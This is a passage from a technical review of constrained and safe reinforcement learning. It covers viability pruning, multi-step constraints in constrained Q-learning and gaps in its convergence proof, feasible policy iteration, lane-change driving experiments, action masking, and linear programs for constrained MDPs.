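If the original limit applies to state-action pairs, the program considers only the actions in S_C(s) when it checks a state. Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the procedure must stop when the table is finite.

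The next table shows the smallest distance that remains in the set for each speed of the car.

| Speed | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The state with distance 2 and speed 3 stays in the set after the first round, because the car can obey the rule for one more step, but the second round removes it. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the car can obey the rule for at least k more steps. If the top speed is 5, a fifth round changes nothing, and the last column matches v(v − 1)/2.

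Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write one round as

K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k)

where K_k is the set after k rounds and Pre(K_k) contains the states with an action that leads into K_k with probability one. They prove that the sets shrink towards the largest set in which the agent can remain for ever. Their theorem also covers continuous states and actions under some technical conditions, which a finite table meets automatically.

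Unlike the Q-learning update, pruning requires a list of the possible next states after each action, though not their probabilities. If no such list is available, the agent has to learn the viable states from data.

### Random transitions

When transitions are random, an action is acceptable only if every possible next state is viable. Castellano and colleagues express this with a function that equals 0 for a safe pair of state and action and minus infinity for an unsafe one. A pair is unsafe if it can cause damage immediately, or if it has any chance of leading to a state in which every action is unsafe.

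This standard can be very strict. Suppose that each attempt to brake independently fails with a probability of 1 percent, leaving the car's speed unchanged. At distance 3 and speed 1, the car passes the wall only if the brakes fail four times in a row, which has a probability of one in 100 million. Pruning still removes this state, along with every other state in which the car is moving, because a long enough series of failures is always possible. Only states in which the car is parked remain viable, so the best safe policy is never to drive.

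A car in a state that is not viable is certain to break the rule eventually if the problem is deterministic, but it may have only a tiny chance of doing so if transitions are random. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a looser definition, which excludes only states from which failure within a fixed number of steps is unavoidable with high probability. This would let the car drive, but would no longer guarantee that it stays safe for ever.

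## What happens when a constraint covers several steps?

A single lane change on a motorway is harmless, but a car that changes lane every few seconds is unpleasant to ride in. Kalweit and colleagues limit this behaviour with a multi-step constraint, which caps the expected cost over the next H steps. Whether an action meets this limit depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the safe action sets change whenever the policy changes. The contraction proof for single-step constraints assumes that these sets are fixed, so it does not apply here. Kalweit and colleagues give a separate theorem for multi-step constraints, but it holds only under conditions that they do not state.

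### Expected cost over the next H steps

Let j(s, a) be the cost of one step. For the lane-change limit it is 1 if the agent changes lane and 0 if it stays. The truncated constraint values J_1 to J_H give the expected total cost over 1 to H steps:

J_1(s, a) = j(s, a)

J_h(s, a) = j(s, a) + E[ J_{h−1}(s′, π(s′)) ] for h = 2, …, H

Here π(s′) is the action the current policy takes in the next state, the safe action with the highest Q-value. J_h(s, a) is therefore the expected cost of taking a now and following the policy for another h − 1 steps. The learner keeps one table for each h. After every transition, it moves the entries part of the way towards these targets, as in Q-learning.

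A step lasts two seconds in the motorway experiments, so H = 5 covers ten seconds, and the threshold is two lane changes. Suppose a car could move left to pass a lorry. Its policy would then stay in lane for one step, move right, stay in lane again and move left. Working back from the end, J_1 is 1 for the final move, J_2 is 0 + 1 = 1, J_3 is 1 + 1 = 2, J_4 is 0 + 2 = 2, and J_5 for moving left now is 1 + 2 = 3. That is more than 2, so moving left is not in the safe action set:

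S(s) = { a : J_5(s, a) ≤ 2 }

An ordinary Q-function adds up rewards over an unlimited future, so it needs a discount factor to keep the total finite. J_H adds up only H costs, so it stays finite without one, and its threshold is a number of lane changes. A discounted total would be a poor substitute. Suppose the limit is two lane changes in any five steps, and γ = 0.9. A car that changes lane at every third step forever has a discounted total of about 3.7, even though it stays within the limit. A car that changes lane three times in a row and then never again breaks the limit, but its total is only about 2.7, so any threshold that allows the first car also allows the second.

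The same recursion can express other limits. If j is the change in speed during a step, the five changes add up to the car's total gain in speed over ten seconds. In an alternative version of the comfort rule, Kalweit and colleagues allow optional lane changes only if this gain is at least 0.25 metres per second.

### The safe set depends on the policy, and the policy on the safe set

The test on J_5 covers only future steps, but in a deterministic problem it can still limit lane changes in every ten-second window, because each window starts with its own test. If J_5 was at most 2 in that test, and the car has since followed the policy that the test assumed, the window contains at most two lane changes. If the car has switched to a different policy, the window may contain more.

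The safe action sets depend on J, the policy depends on the safe sets, and J depends on the policy, which keeps changing during learning. Kalweit and colleagues handle this circular dependence by using the latest estimates. The current J gives the safe sets, the sets and the Q-function give a policy, and that policy supplies the next targets for J. The program therefore has to recompute the safe set of a stored state as training proceeds. It is not obvious that the sets and the policy will ever become consistent with each other.

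### The proof of Theorem 1

Kalweit and colleagues prove their theorem for constrained policy iteration, a planning method that repeats two steps. The first step computes the value of the current policy, π_k, in every state. The second forms a new policy, π_{k+1}, which in each state takes the highest-valued of the actions that are safe under π_k. According to the theorem, this procedure converges to the optimal deterministic policy for any set of multi-step constraints.

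The proof uses a stricter limit than the lane-change rule. In the proof, J_H counts how many times the agent breaks a single-step limit within H steps, and an action is safe only if this count is zero:

S_k(s) = { a : J_H(s, a) = 0 under π_k }

The main step is an inequality from ordinary policy iteration, in which V_k and Q_k are the values of π_k:

V_k(s) ≤ max over a in S_k(s) of Q_k(s, a)

The right-hand side is the value of taking the best safe action once and then returning to the old policy. If this is at least as good as the old policy in every state, then taking the best safe action at every step is too. Without constraints, the inequality always holds because the old policy's action is one of the candidates. With constraints, that action is a candidate only if it belongs to S_k(s). Kalweit and colleagues do not check that it does, or require S_k(s) to contain any actions. Two small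 examples, not taken from their paper, show the consequences.

### Two steps that each look affordable

The first case has a threshold above zero, like the lane-change rule. At each step of a two-step run, the agent chooses between a costly action (cost 1, reward 1) and a free action (cost 0, reward 0). The total cost must not exceed 1. The best plan is to take the costly action first and then the free one, for a return of 1. The opposite order returns only γ, because the reward arrives one step later.

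The table shows what constrained policy iteration does if it starts from the policy that always takes the free action. It lists J_2 for the two actions at step 1. At step 2 only one step remains, so the costly action has a cost of 1 and always satisfies the constraint.

| Round | Old policy | J_2 of costly action at step 1 | J_2 of free action at step 1 | New policy | Cost of new policy | Return of new policy |
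|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free, free | 1 | 0 | costly, costly | 2 | 1 + γ |
| 2 | costly, costly | 2 | 1 | free, costly | 1 | γ |
| 3 | free, costly | 2 | 1 | free, costly | 1 | γ |

In the first round, the test at step 1 is calculated with the free action at step 2. But the policy changes at both steps at once, so an agent that followed the new policy during training would exceed its limit even though each action had passed the test. In the second round, the test at step 1 includes the costly action at step 2, so only the free action passes. The policy at step 2 stays the same because the test there doesn't include the cost already incurred. The iteration converges to a policy with a return of γ and never reaches the plan that returns 1.

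The return also falls from 1 + γ to γ in the second round, which the inequality in the proof should rule out. The inequality fails because the policy "costly, costly" does not pass its own test at step 1.

If the limit applies afresh at each step, an agent that starts at step 2 should take the costly action, but the best plan from step 1 needs the free action at step 2. No single policy is then best from both steps, so the optimal policy that the theorem guarantees does not exist. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example of the same problem for discounted totals, in which the best policy depends on the probability of starting in each state.

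### A policy that never settles

In the two-step case, the iteration at least converges. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem in which it never does. They list the paper by Kalweit and colleagues as one of two unpublished preprints that appear to address a similar problem, but note that neither preprint's examples show the instability.

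Their agent starts at a junction, with a crash to its left and a second state to its right. The goal is beyond the second state. The agent chooses left or right, then moves in that direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the junction. Each step has a reward of −1, so going left has the higher value because a crash ends the run sooner. The probability of ever crashing must not exceed 0.85.

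Suppose the current policy always goes right. If the agent went left once and then right on every later visit, it would crash with a probability of 0.82. Going left therefore passes the test, so the new policy goes left on every visit, which raises the probability to 0.89. Going left now fails the test, so the next policy goes right again, and the cycle repeats forever.

This limit covers the whole run, but a truncated constraint value can cause the same cycle. Over three steps, the probability of a crash is 0.763 if the agent goes left and then right on its next visit to the junction, and 0.847 if it goes left both times. With a threshold of 0.8 on J_3, the policy alternates between left and right.

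Lee and colleagues warn that researchers can easily miss this problem. With certain training settings, the oscillation looks like ordinary noise, especially when a neural network estimates the values, because researchers don't expect clean convergence in that case.

### Lengthening the horizon one step at a time

Lee and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by starting with a horizon of one step. The probability of crashing in the next step depends only on the current action, so the program can find the first safe sets without knowing the policy. It computes the best policy within those sets and uses it to estimate the two-step probabilities. These may rule out more actions, so the program recomputes the policy before estimating the three-step probabilities, and so on up to a horizon of N. An action that fails at any horizon never returns to the safe set.

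At the junction, the agent goes left at first. The probability of crashing after going left is 0.7 for horizons of one and two steps, and 0.847 for three and four. At five steps it rises to 0.878, which exceeds the limit of 0.85, so going left is permanently ruled out and the agent goes right from then on. Any finite problem must settle in a similar way, because the sets of allowed actions can only shrink as the horizon grows and so stop changing at some point. After that, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed sets of actions.

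The resulting policy may be too cautious. An action can be excluded because of what an early policy would have done next, and it stays excluded even if a later policy would have made it safe.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with a cliff, where each move goes in the intended direction with a probability of 0.5 and in a random direction otherwise. They first ran value iteration for 50 rounds with safe sets that depended on the current policy. For thresholds around 0.8, the policy was within the limit according to the program's estimates, but its true probability of failure was above the limit. With recursive constraints and a horizon of 15 steps, they saw neither violations nor oscillation. But the method needs a model of the transitions, and they left a version that learns without one to future work.

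*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), by the same three researchers, defines a stable update for the same problem. They prove that the update meets only some of their requirements, and its policies are more cautious than those from recursive constraints. They then relax it with a heuristic called adaptive hysteresis, which is stable at the junction and less cautious than both earlier methods but lacks the same proof.

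### A starting policy that is unsafe everywhere

The second case tests the proof as Kalweit and colleagues wrote it, with no violations allowed. It has two states, A and B. In each, a safe action moves the agent to the other state and an unsafe action leaves it where it is. An agent that always takes the safe action never breaks the limit.

Suppose H = 2 and the starting policy takes the unsafe action in both states. At A, the unsafe action adds a violation immediately. The safe action adds none, but it leads to B, where the starting policy causes one at the next step. Neither action at A has a violation count of zero, and the same is true at B. Both safe sets are therefore empty, so constrained policy iteration has no action to choose and cannot complete its first round.

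The theorem does hold if every state has an action in S_C(s) and the starting policy always takes such an action. The old policy then never breaks a limit, so an action has a count of zero exactly when it belongs to S_C(s). The new policy also chooses from S_C(s), and the sets never change. The procedure is then ordinary policy iteration with the unsafe actions removed, and it finds the best safe policy. But this result only concerns single-step constraints, which the contraction argument already covers, and it doesn't depend on H.

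*Adaptive dynamic programming for nonaffine nonlinear optimal control problem with state constraints* (2019) includes the missing condition in a theorem on constrained policy iteration, which requires the starting policy to be feasible. A feasible policy satisfies the constraints from every state where some policy can.

If some states have no safe action, a fixed H can be too small. If the braking car accelerates at distance 5 and speed 2, it can obey the rule for two steps but must break it at the third. If its current policy always brakes as hard as possible, accelerating passes the test with H = 2 but fails it with H = 3.

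### Feasible policy iteration

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) solves both problems for deterministic systems with a limit at every step. It replaces the fixed horizon with a feasibility function F, which is zero in a state if the policy never breaks the limit from there and positive otherwise. One choice is F = γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, so F is larger when the violation comes sooner. The states where F is zero form the policy's feasible region.

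Each round computes the value and the feasibility function of the current policy and then changes the policy by two rules:

1. Inside the feasible region, take the action with the highest value among those that lead to another state in the region.
2. Outside the region, ignore the reward and take the action that gives the lowest F.

For example, suppose the car's starting policy never changes speed. The feasible region then contains only the states where the car is parked. In the first round, the second rule makes the car brake if its speed is 1 or 2. A parked car must stay parked, because moving off would take it out of the region. The new policy can stop safely from speed 1 at any distance and from speed 2 at a distance of at least 1, so these states join the region. In the second round, a parked car may move off if it has room.

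The region never shrinks, because the first rule keeps the agent inside it. Yang and colleagues prove that the values inside it never fall either. After k rounds, the error in F is at most γ^k times its initial size. The shortfall in value relative to the best policy that stays inside the starting region shrinks at least as fast. Any later round can also count as the start, so as the region grows, the shortfall can be measured against the best policy in the larger region. In a finite problem, the method reaches the largest possible region and the best safe policy after finitely many rounds.

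Feasible policy iteration and backward pruning find the same viable states. Feasible policy iteration starts with too few states and adds more, so an engineer who stops it early still has a policy that is safe throughout its region. Backward pruning starts with too many and removes those that aren't viable, so until it finishes, its set can include states from which a crash is certain.

The second rule also resolves the case of A and B. Yang and colleagues place limits on states, but the same calculation works for limits on actions. Let F be the discounted number of violations, with γ = 0.9. The starting policy violates the limit at every step, so F is 10 in both states. Taking the safe action once and then following the starting policy gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, while taking the unsafe action first gives 1 + 9 = 10. The new policy therefore takes the safe action in both states, and F falls to zero.

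Yang and colleagues first tested a table-based version of the method in four small grid worlds. Their program kept a second table for costs, used it to remove infeasible actions, and chose among the rest by reward. It quickly reached zero violations and the best return in all four. Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty on violations that the program adjusts during training, converged more slowly and oscillated.

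A neural network seldom outputs exactly zero, so the network version counts a state as feasible if the estimate of γ^N is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, for example, this requires at least 230 steps without a violation, so the horizon is again finite, though long. On four standard control tasks, the trained policies never broke the limit. On four harder robot-navigation tasks, Yang and colleagues report violations near zero.

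Feasible policy iteration does not directly handle a limit such as two lane changes in ten seconds. An engineer can turn that limit into a single-step constraint by adding the last four actions to the state, just as the parcel robot could record its recent counts of people. A lane change is then safe if fewer than two of those four actions were lane changes. The safe sets no longer depend on the policy, and the limit holds in every ten-second window instead of on average. The rule about gaining 0.25 metres per second cannot be rewritten this way because it depends on what the car will do next.

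## How well has constrained Q-learning worked in tests?

The main test of constrained Q-learning is the 2020 lane-change study in which Kalweit and colleagues introduced the method. Their agent followed every rule while driving close to its desired speed, whereas each alternative either drove slowly or often broke rules. The study gives weaker evidence about the restricted maximum itself, because only one of its three comparisons tests that change alone. Later studies use the same learning target in other settings, but no independent group appears to have repeated the original experiment.

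### The lane-change experiment

The experiment took place in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. At each step the agent chose to stay in its lane, move left or move right. Its reward depended only on speed:

r = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired

A car with a target speed of 30 metres per second received a reward of 0.8 per step when following a lorry at 24 metres per second, so it could increase its reward by overtaking. Three rules limited how it could overtake.

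The safety rule kept the car on the road and allowed a lane change only if a planner, which predicted how the surrounding cars would move, found that the change would leave enough distance. The keep-right rule, modelled on German traffic law, made the agent move right if it could drive at its desired speed for at least ten seconds in both its own lane and the lane to its right before catching up with another car. The agent could not move left if its own lane and the lane to its left were both clear for that long. The comfort rule was the multi-step limit of two lane changes in ten seconds.

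Kalweit and colleagues considered online training infeasible because it needs so many actions. They trained every agent on the same 500,000 transitions of random driving, for 2.5 million gradient steps. They repeated the training ten times for each method and tested the agents in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles.

Constrained DQN was the only method that satisfied all the rules at every step. It made the most use of the permitted lane changes, reached a high speed and varied least between runs. Kalweit and colleagues put its advantage in rule violations at "orders of magnitude". The three baselines failed in different ways:

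| Method | How it treated the keep-right and comfort rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Policy Extraction | Filtered actions only when driving | Never changed lane in any run |
| Reward shaping | Subtracted penalties from the reward | Inconsistent between runs; slow or many violations |
| Loss penalties | Penalised the learned values of forbidden actions | Inconsistent between runs; slow or many violations |

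### How much of the result comes from the restricted maximum?

Part of Constrained DQN's advantage comes from how the agents chose actions while driving. Constrained DQN checked all three rules before each action. The agents with reward shaping and loss penalties checked only the safety rule, using the same planner, which is why they had no safety violations either. They could break the keep-right rule whenever doing so had the highest learned value, while Constrained DQN could break it only when safety took priority. Constrained DQN's comfort record is more informative, because the agent had to learn to predict its own lane changes.

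The shaped reward also penalised behaviour that the rules allow. It penalised every lane change, including the first two in ten seconds, and every step outside the rightmost lane, even during legal overtaking. Large penalties give an agent reason to stay behind the lorry, while small ones give it little reason to keep right. Kalweit and colleagues saw this pattern when they searched for good weights, as every setting gave either high speed with many violations or low speed with few. They took this as evidence that weights are hard to choose, but penalising only actual violations might have worked better.

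Kalweit and colleagues sampled only 50 random configurations for each of the two penalty methods and trained them for 1.25 million gradient steps, half the length of the main experiment. After excluding configurations that had learned only to drive straight ahead, they selected the one with the fewest violations. This criterion favours cautious agents, so the final comparison may understate how fast agents trained with the penalty methods could drive if allowed a few more violations.

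Kalweit and colleagues call the method with loss penalties Lagrangian, but its weights stayed fixed during training, whereas a standard Lagrangian method adjusts its multipliers until the agent meets the limit. The penalty also worked differently. For a forbidden action with target y, the program minimised

(y − Q)² + λQ²

The minimum is at Q = y/(1 + λ), so a weight of λ = 1 halves the action's value, which makes the action less attractive but does not rule it out. The experiment therefore does not show how constrained DQN compares with an adjusted multiplier.

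Safe Policy Extraction applies the same rules when the agent acts, so comparing it with constrained Q-learning isolates the effect of the restricted maximum. Its agent never changed lane, which supports the argument from the decision tree. But this is puzzling, because the keep-right rule should have forced the agent to the right whenever there was room, unless it was already in the rightmost lane or another rule prevented the move. Kalweit and colleagues do not explain the failure, but one possible cause is the comfort rule. A policy trained without limits has no reason to avoid frequent lane changes. If the program predicted several more after any first one, the filter would have blocked every lane change. The failure would then be due to a poor estimate of future lane changes, not the problem shown in the decision tree.

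### Training on recorded traffic

Kalweit and colleagues also trained constrained DQN on HighD, a data set containing 147 hours of German motorway traffic filmed from above. They extracted the five seconds before and after each lane change and divided them into two-second steps. This gave about 20,000 transitions, or roughly 11 hours of driving, with about 5,000 lane changes.

They then tested the agent in SUMO. With 20 to 40 vehicles, it performed as well as the agent trained in simulation, although it had learned from only a twenty-fifth as many transitions. With 50 or more, the gap between the two was larger. It still did better than Safe Policy Extraction trained in the simulator, but that agent was easy to beat because it never changed lanes.

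How the data were selected may have contributed to the gap. Every recorded sequence contained exactly one lane change, so the agent saw few long stretches where heavy traffic keeps a driver in lane. The human drivers in the recordings also behave differently from SUMO's simulated drivers. Kalweit and colleagues did not separate these possible causes.

The researchers describe the result as a major step towards use in real systems. It shows that the method can learn a workable policy from a small set of human driving data. But the agent never drove on a real road. It learned from real data and was tested in a simulator, the reverse of what deployment requires. An agent that performs well among simulated drivers may still meet human reactions that neither the recordings nor the simulator contain.

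### Imitating a driver who breaks the rule

In the same year, the same four researchers used the restricted maximum to imitate a driver while adding a rule that the driver did not follow. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* starts from recorded actions and infers a reward that would explain them. It assumes that the driver chooses better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q∗). If, in some situation, a driver stays in lane three times as often as moving left, the method infers that Q∗ is higher for staying by ln 3, or about 1.1. It then uses the inferred reward to learn a second Q-function with the restricted update.

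The researchers wanted to transfer the driving style of a fully trained agent, which had never learned to keep right, to a motorway with Germany's keep-right rule. They trained a new agent for 100,000 iterations on 50,000 of the original agent's transitions. They tested five training runs on a three-lane road, with 20 scenarios for each of 13 traffic levels from 30 to 90 vehicles. The new agent drove only slightly slower than the original and broke no rules in any scenario. Even 1,000 transitions, about half an hour of driving, were enough for good performance.

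The researchers also trained a constrained DQN on the true reward with the same amount of data and number of iterations, and it performed much worse. They suggest that the inferred reward is easier to learn from because it already contains information about long-term consequences. The constrained DQN in the main lane-change study had ten times as many transitions and 25 times as many updates, so this result is better evidence of how much training the method needs than of how well it can eventually drive.

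### Later driving studies

*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) contains the clearest later use of the restricted target. Its agent chooses between whole manoeuvres, called options, such as a lane change that takes about five seconds. A manoeuvre is available only if it passes a safety check. Once a manoeuvre starts, it is usually the only one available until it finishes or becomes unsafe. Both the learning target and the agent's choice use the highest estimated value among the available manoeuvres.

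The safety check compares braking distances. If both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a car at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop and the car ahead, at 20 metres per second, needs 40. The gap must then exceed 50 metres plus a safety margin. This leaves room to stop later as well as now, like the viability condition for the braking car. Emergency braking is always available, so the agent always has an action to choose.

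De Cooman and Suykens trained ten agents for each of four designs on a simulated three-lane motorway. Three designs used manoeuvres, and the fourth controlled speed and position directly within safe bounds. The design that combined continuous speed control with lane-change manoeuvres earned the highest average reward and varied least between runs, though it took about 30 percent longer to train than the direct-control design. No agent crashed during training or evaluation.

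The fourth design did not crash either, although it used neither manoeuvres nor a restricted maximum over a set of choices. The braking check, which all four designs shared, therefore more likely explains the safety record. De Cooman and Suykens cite Kalweit and colleagues for the need to restrict the learning target, but do not test an agent without that restriction.

*How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing it. Its method, SafeDQN, trains one network to estimate reward and another to estimate future crashes. When the agent acts, SafeDQN combines the two estimates, using a penalty for crashes that it adjusts during training. In the main version, the reward network's target does not depend on the crash estimate. This resembles Safe Policy Extraction, although SafeDQN weighs risk instead of forbidding actions. In an alternative version, both networks'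 targets use the action with the best combined score, so the crash estimate also affects what the reward network learns.

Each version ran four times in six SUMO scenarios, with two million training steps per run. The table gives the average of the highest returns among the safest policies from each run, along with the matching crash rates.

| Scenario | Return, separate targets | Return, combined targets | Crashes, separate targets | Crashes, combined targets |
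|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 150 | 158 | 0% | 0% |
| Right turn | 156 | 151 | 0% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 44 | 97 | 0% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 107 | 96 | 18% | 38% |
| Motorway merge | 5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Motorway split | 132 | 88 | 0% | 1% |

Only two differences are large compared with the variation between runs. Combined targets more than doubled the return at the roundabout but doubled the crash rate in motorway driving. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that more complicated constrained objectives, for which they cite constrained DQN, did not improve performance or safety.

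That conclusion is only weak evidence against constrained DQN, because their results did not include it. Their reward also included a penalty of 100 for every crash, so the reward network would seldom have given dangerous actions high values, and restricting the target would have changed little.

A more recent driving study, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), also combines penalties with a filter. Safety is one of the objectives in the lorry's reward. The filter checks the gaps to the vehicle ahead in the current lane and to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new one, and blocks the lane change if they are too small. Because the reward also discourages risky manoeuvres, you could not tell from the lorry's safety how much the filter contributed.

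### Robots, factories and power systems

Outside driving, the restricted maximum is usually called action masking. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to obstacle avoidance, where the permitted range of movement changes as the agent moves. In the discrete-action version, the agent considers only valid actions, both when it chooses an action and when it computes its learning target. Simulations of the assembly-line DQN in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* showed that masking can speed up learning considerably, consistent with the savings in the tree experiments.

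*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for the chemical industry that is also called constrained Q-learning. It aims to keep a process within its limits for a whole run with high probability. For each limit, a neural network learns to predict the worst violation from the present step to the end of the run. The controller then chooses the action with the highest Q-value among those whose predicted violation, plus a safety margin, is at most zero. The program simulates many runs and adjusts the margins until violations are rare enough.

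Pan and colleagues compared constrained Q-learning with nonlinear model predictive control, a standard method that plans ahead using a model of the process, on two benchmark processes and report favourable results. Their safe sets come from learned predictions, so the results depend on the quality of those predictions and margins as well as on the choice of action. Kalweit and colleagues, by contrast, could check two of their three rules exactly.

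In power systems, an engineer can sometimes avoid masking. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) trains an agent to run a battery that evens out sudden changes in solar output. At each step, the program calculates the lowest and highest battery power that satisfy the limits. The agent chooses a number from −1 to 1, which the program scales to this range. If the range is −20 to 60 kilowatts, for example, an output of 0 means 20 kilowatts. Every output is feasible, so an ordinary learning target needs no further restriction. This method works because the feasible powers form a single interval. The study doesn't test how well a restricted maximum performs.

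### Has anyone replicated the original result?

No one appears to have published a replication of the lane-change or HighD experiment. The imitation study comes from the same researchers, and the later independent studies change the task, the algorithm or both. None of them compares a restricted target with Safe Policy Extraction under the same rules, the comparison that produced the most striking result in 2020.

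The wide use of masks doesn't show how well they compare with filters applied at run time, because engineers may use a mask without ever having made that comparison. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) describes practitioners adopting masks early for a computational reason. Graphics processors work fastest when every state has the same list of actions, so programs keep the full list and mask the invalid entries.

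*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that masking consistently speeds up learning and improves safety across robots, cars and traffic signals. It also notes that most studies use simulators unrelated to driving or fixed masks that ignore the vehicle's current state. According to the paper, no known earlier study benchmarks state-dependent masks against other ways of reducing the action space in a realistic driving simulator.

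## Why does the method fail for a budget on expected total cost?

Constrained Q-learning needs a set of safe actions in each state. The standard constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), does not come with one. It has a distribution μ over starting states, a budget B and the following task:

maximise E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ] subject to E[ c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + … ] ≤ B

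Both averages are over the starting states in μ and everything that can happen afterwards. The policy may be random and may depend on the past. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

### Why no list of safe actions is enough

With an expected budget of 5, the weather-dependent robot could pass ten people on every rainy trip only if it passed none on dry ones. An engineer who knew what the robot did on dry trips could still write a correct list of safe actions for rainy ones. In other problems, no such list is correct. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* contains an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move to the right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which lowers the expected cost. The discount factor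 is 0, so only the first step counts. The expected cost must not exceed 0, and the run starts on the left with probability 0.8.

Let p be the probability that the agent stays when it is on the left. Then

expected reward = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2

expected cost = 0.8(1 − p) − 0.2

The cost is at most 0 only if p is at least 0.75, so the best policy stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. Always moving would earn 1 but cost 0.6, which exceeds the limit. Always staying meets the limit but earns only 0.2, so the best deterministic policy earns half as much as the best randomized one.

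No safe action set for the left state lets the agent earn 0.4. If the set contains only staying, the agent earns 0.2. If it contains moving, with or without staying, constrained Q-learning always chooses to move, because moving has the higher reward, and the agent exceeds the budget.

The multi-step constraint that Kalweit and colleagues use also fails here. Over the one step that counts, moving from the left state has a truncated value of 1, which is above the limit of 0, so the agent always stays. The budget allows some moves only because runs that start on the right earn a credit, and a test applied at the left state doesn't include that credit.

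### How much does the agent have to randomise?

The agent in this example can choose at random each time it is on the left. The operator of a large fleet could instead have a quarter of the agents always move and the rest always stay, and the average reward and cost would be the same.

An optimal policy generally needs very little randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with M budgets, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy, which uses one per state. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

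In some continuous problems, deterministic policies can do as well as randomised ones. Suppose the left state is a strip of ground one metre long, and the agent starts at a random point on it. If the agent moves when it starts in the first 25 centimetres and stays otherwise, its policy is deterministic but also earns 0.4, because the starting position replaces the random choice. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses a general version of this result, which says that deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected reward and cost that randomised ones can, provided the starting and transition probabilities never concentrate on single states.

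In the two-state problem, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost would not produce the right policy by itself. A penalty of 1 makes staying and moving equally good, and any other penalty makes one of them better every time.

### The best policy depends on the start

Let β be the probability of starting on the left. For β above 0.5, the best probability of staying is (2β − 1)/β. The table shows how this probability changes with β.

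| Probability of starting on the left | Best probability of staying there | Expected reward | Best deterministic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy for β = 0.6 exceeds the budget at β = 0.8, and the best policy for β = 0.8 is needlessly cautious at β = 0.6. The Q-learning update doesn't contain the starting distribution, with or without a restricted maximum, so the learner lacks information it needs.

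### Occupancy measures and the linear program

If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can solve the problem exactly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to limits on other weighted sums. The probabilities in a policy are awkward unknowns for this purpose, because the chance of reaching a later state involves products of them. The solution is to use a different set of unknowns, the occupancy measure:

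x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · sum over t of γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The quantity x(s, a) is the discounted share of the run that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected discounted reward is the sum of r(s, a) · x(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form.

The shares have to be consistent with the transition probabilities. For every state s,

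sum over a of x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s) + γ · sum over s′ and a′ of x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the share of the run spent in s. The right side adds the contribution from starting there to the contribution from arriving from other states, or from s itself. The complete linear program is:

1. Choose non-negative numbers x(s, a) that maximise the sum of r(s, a) · x(s, a).
2. Require the consistency equation to hold in every state.
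3. Require the sum of c(s, a) · x(s, a) to be at most (1 − γ) · B.

The solution determines the agent's policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share of s. If that total is zero, the agent never visits s, so the policy can assign any action there.

In the two-state example, the two shares on the left must add up to 0.8 and the share on the right is 0.2. The budget caps the share for moving at 0.2. The program's solution sets it to exactly 0.2, so the probability of moving is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, as before.

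Occupancy measures also show why the agent doesn't need to remember the past. The shares of any policy that uses memory can be converted into a policy that depends only on the current state. The original policy's shares satisfy the consistency equations for the new policy. With the action probabilities fixed, those equations have only one solution, so the two policies have the same shares and therefore the same expected reward and cost.

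This argument requires all the totals to use the same discount factor. Szepesvári cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg that, with m states and 2m − 1 limits that all have different discount factors, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm exists for this check unless P = NP. The linear program also needs a known model and has one unknown for every state-action pair, so it cannot directly replace a deep Q-network on a motorway.

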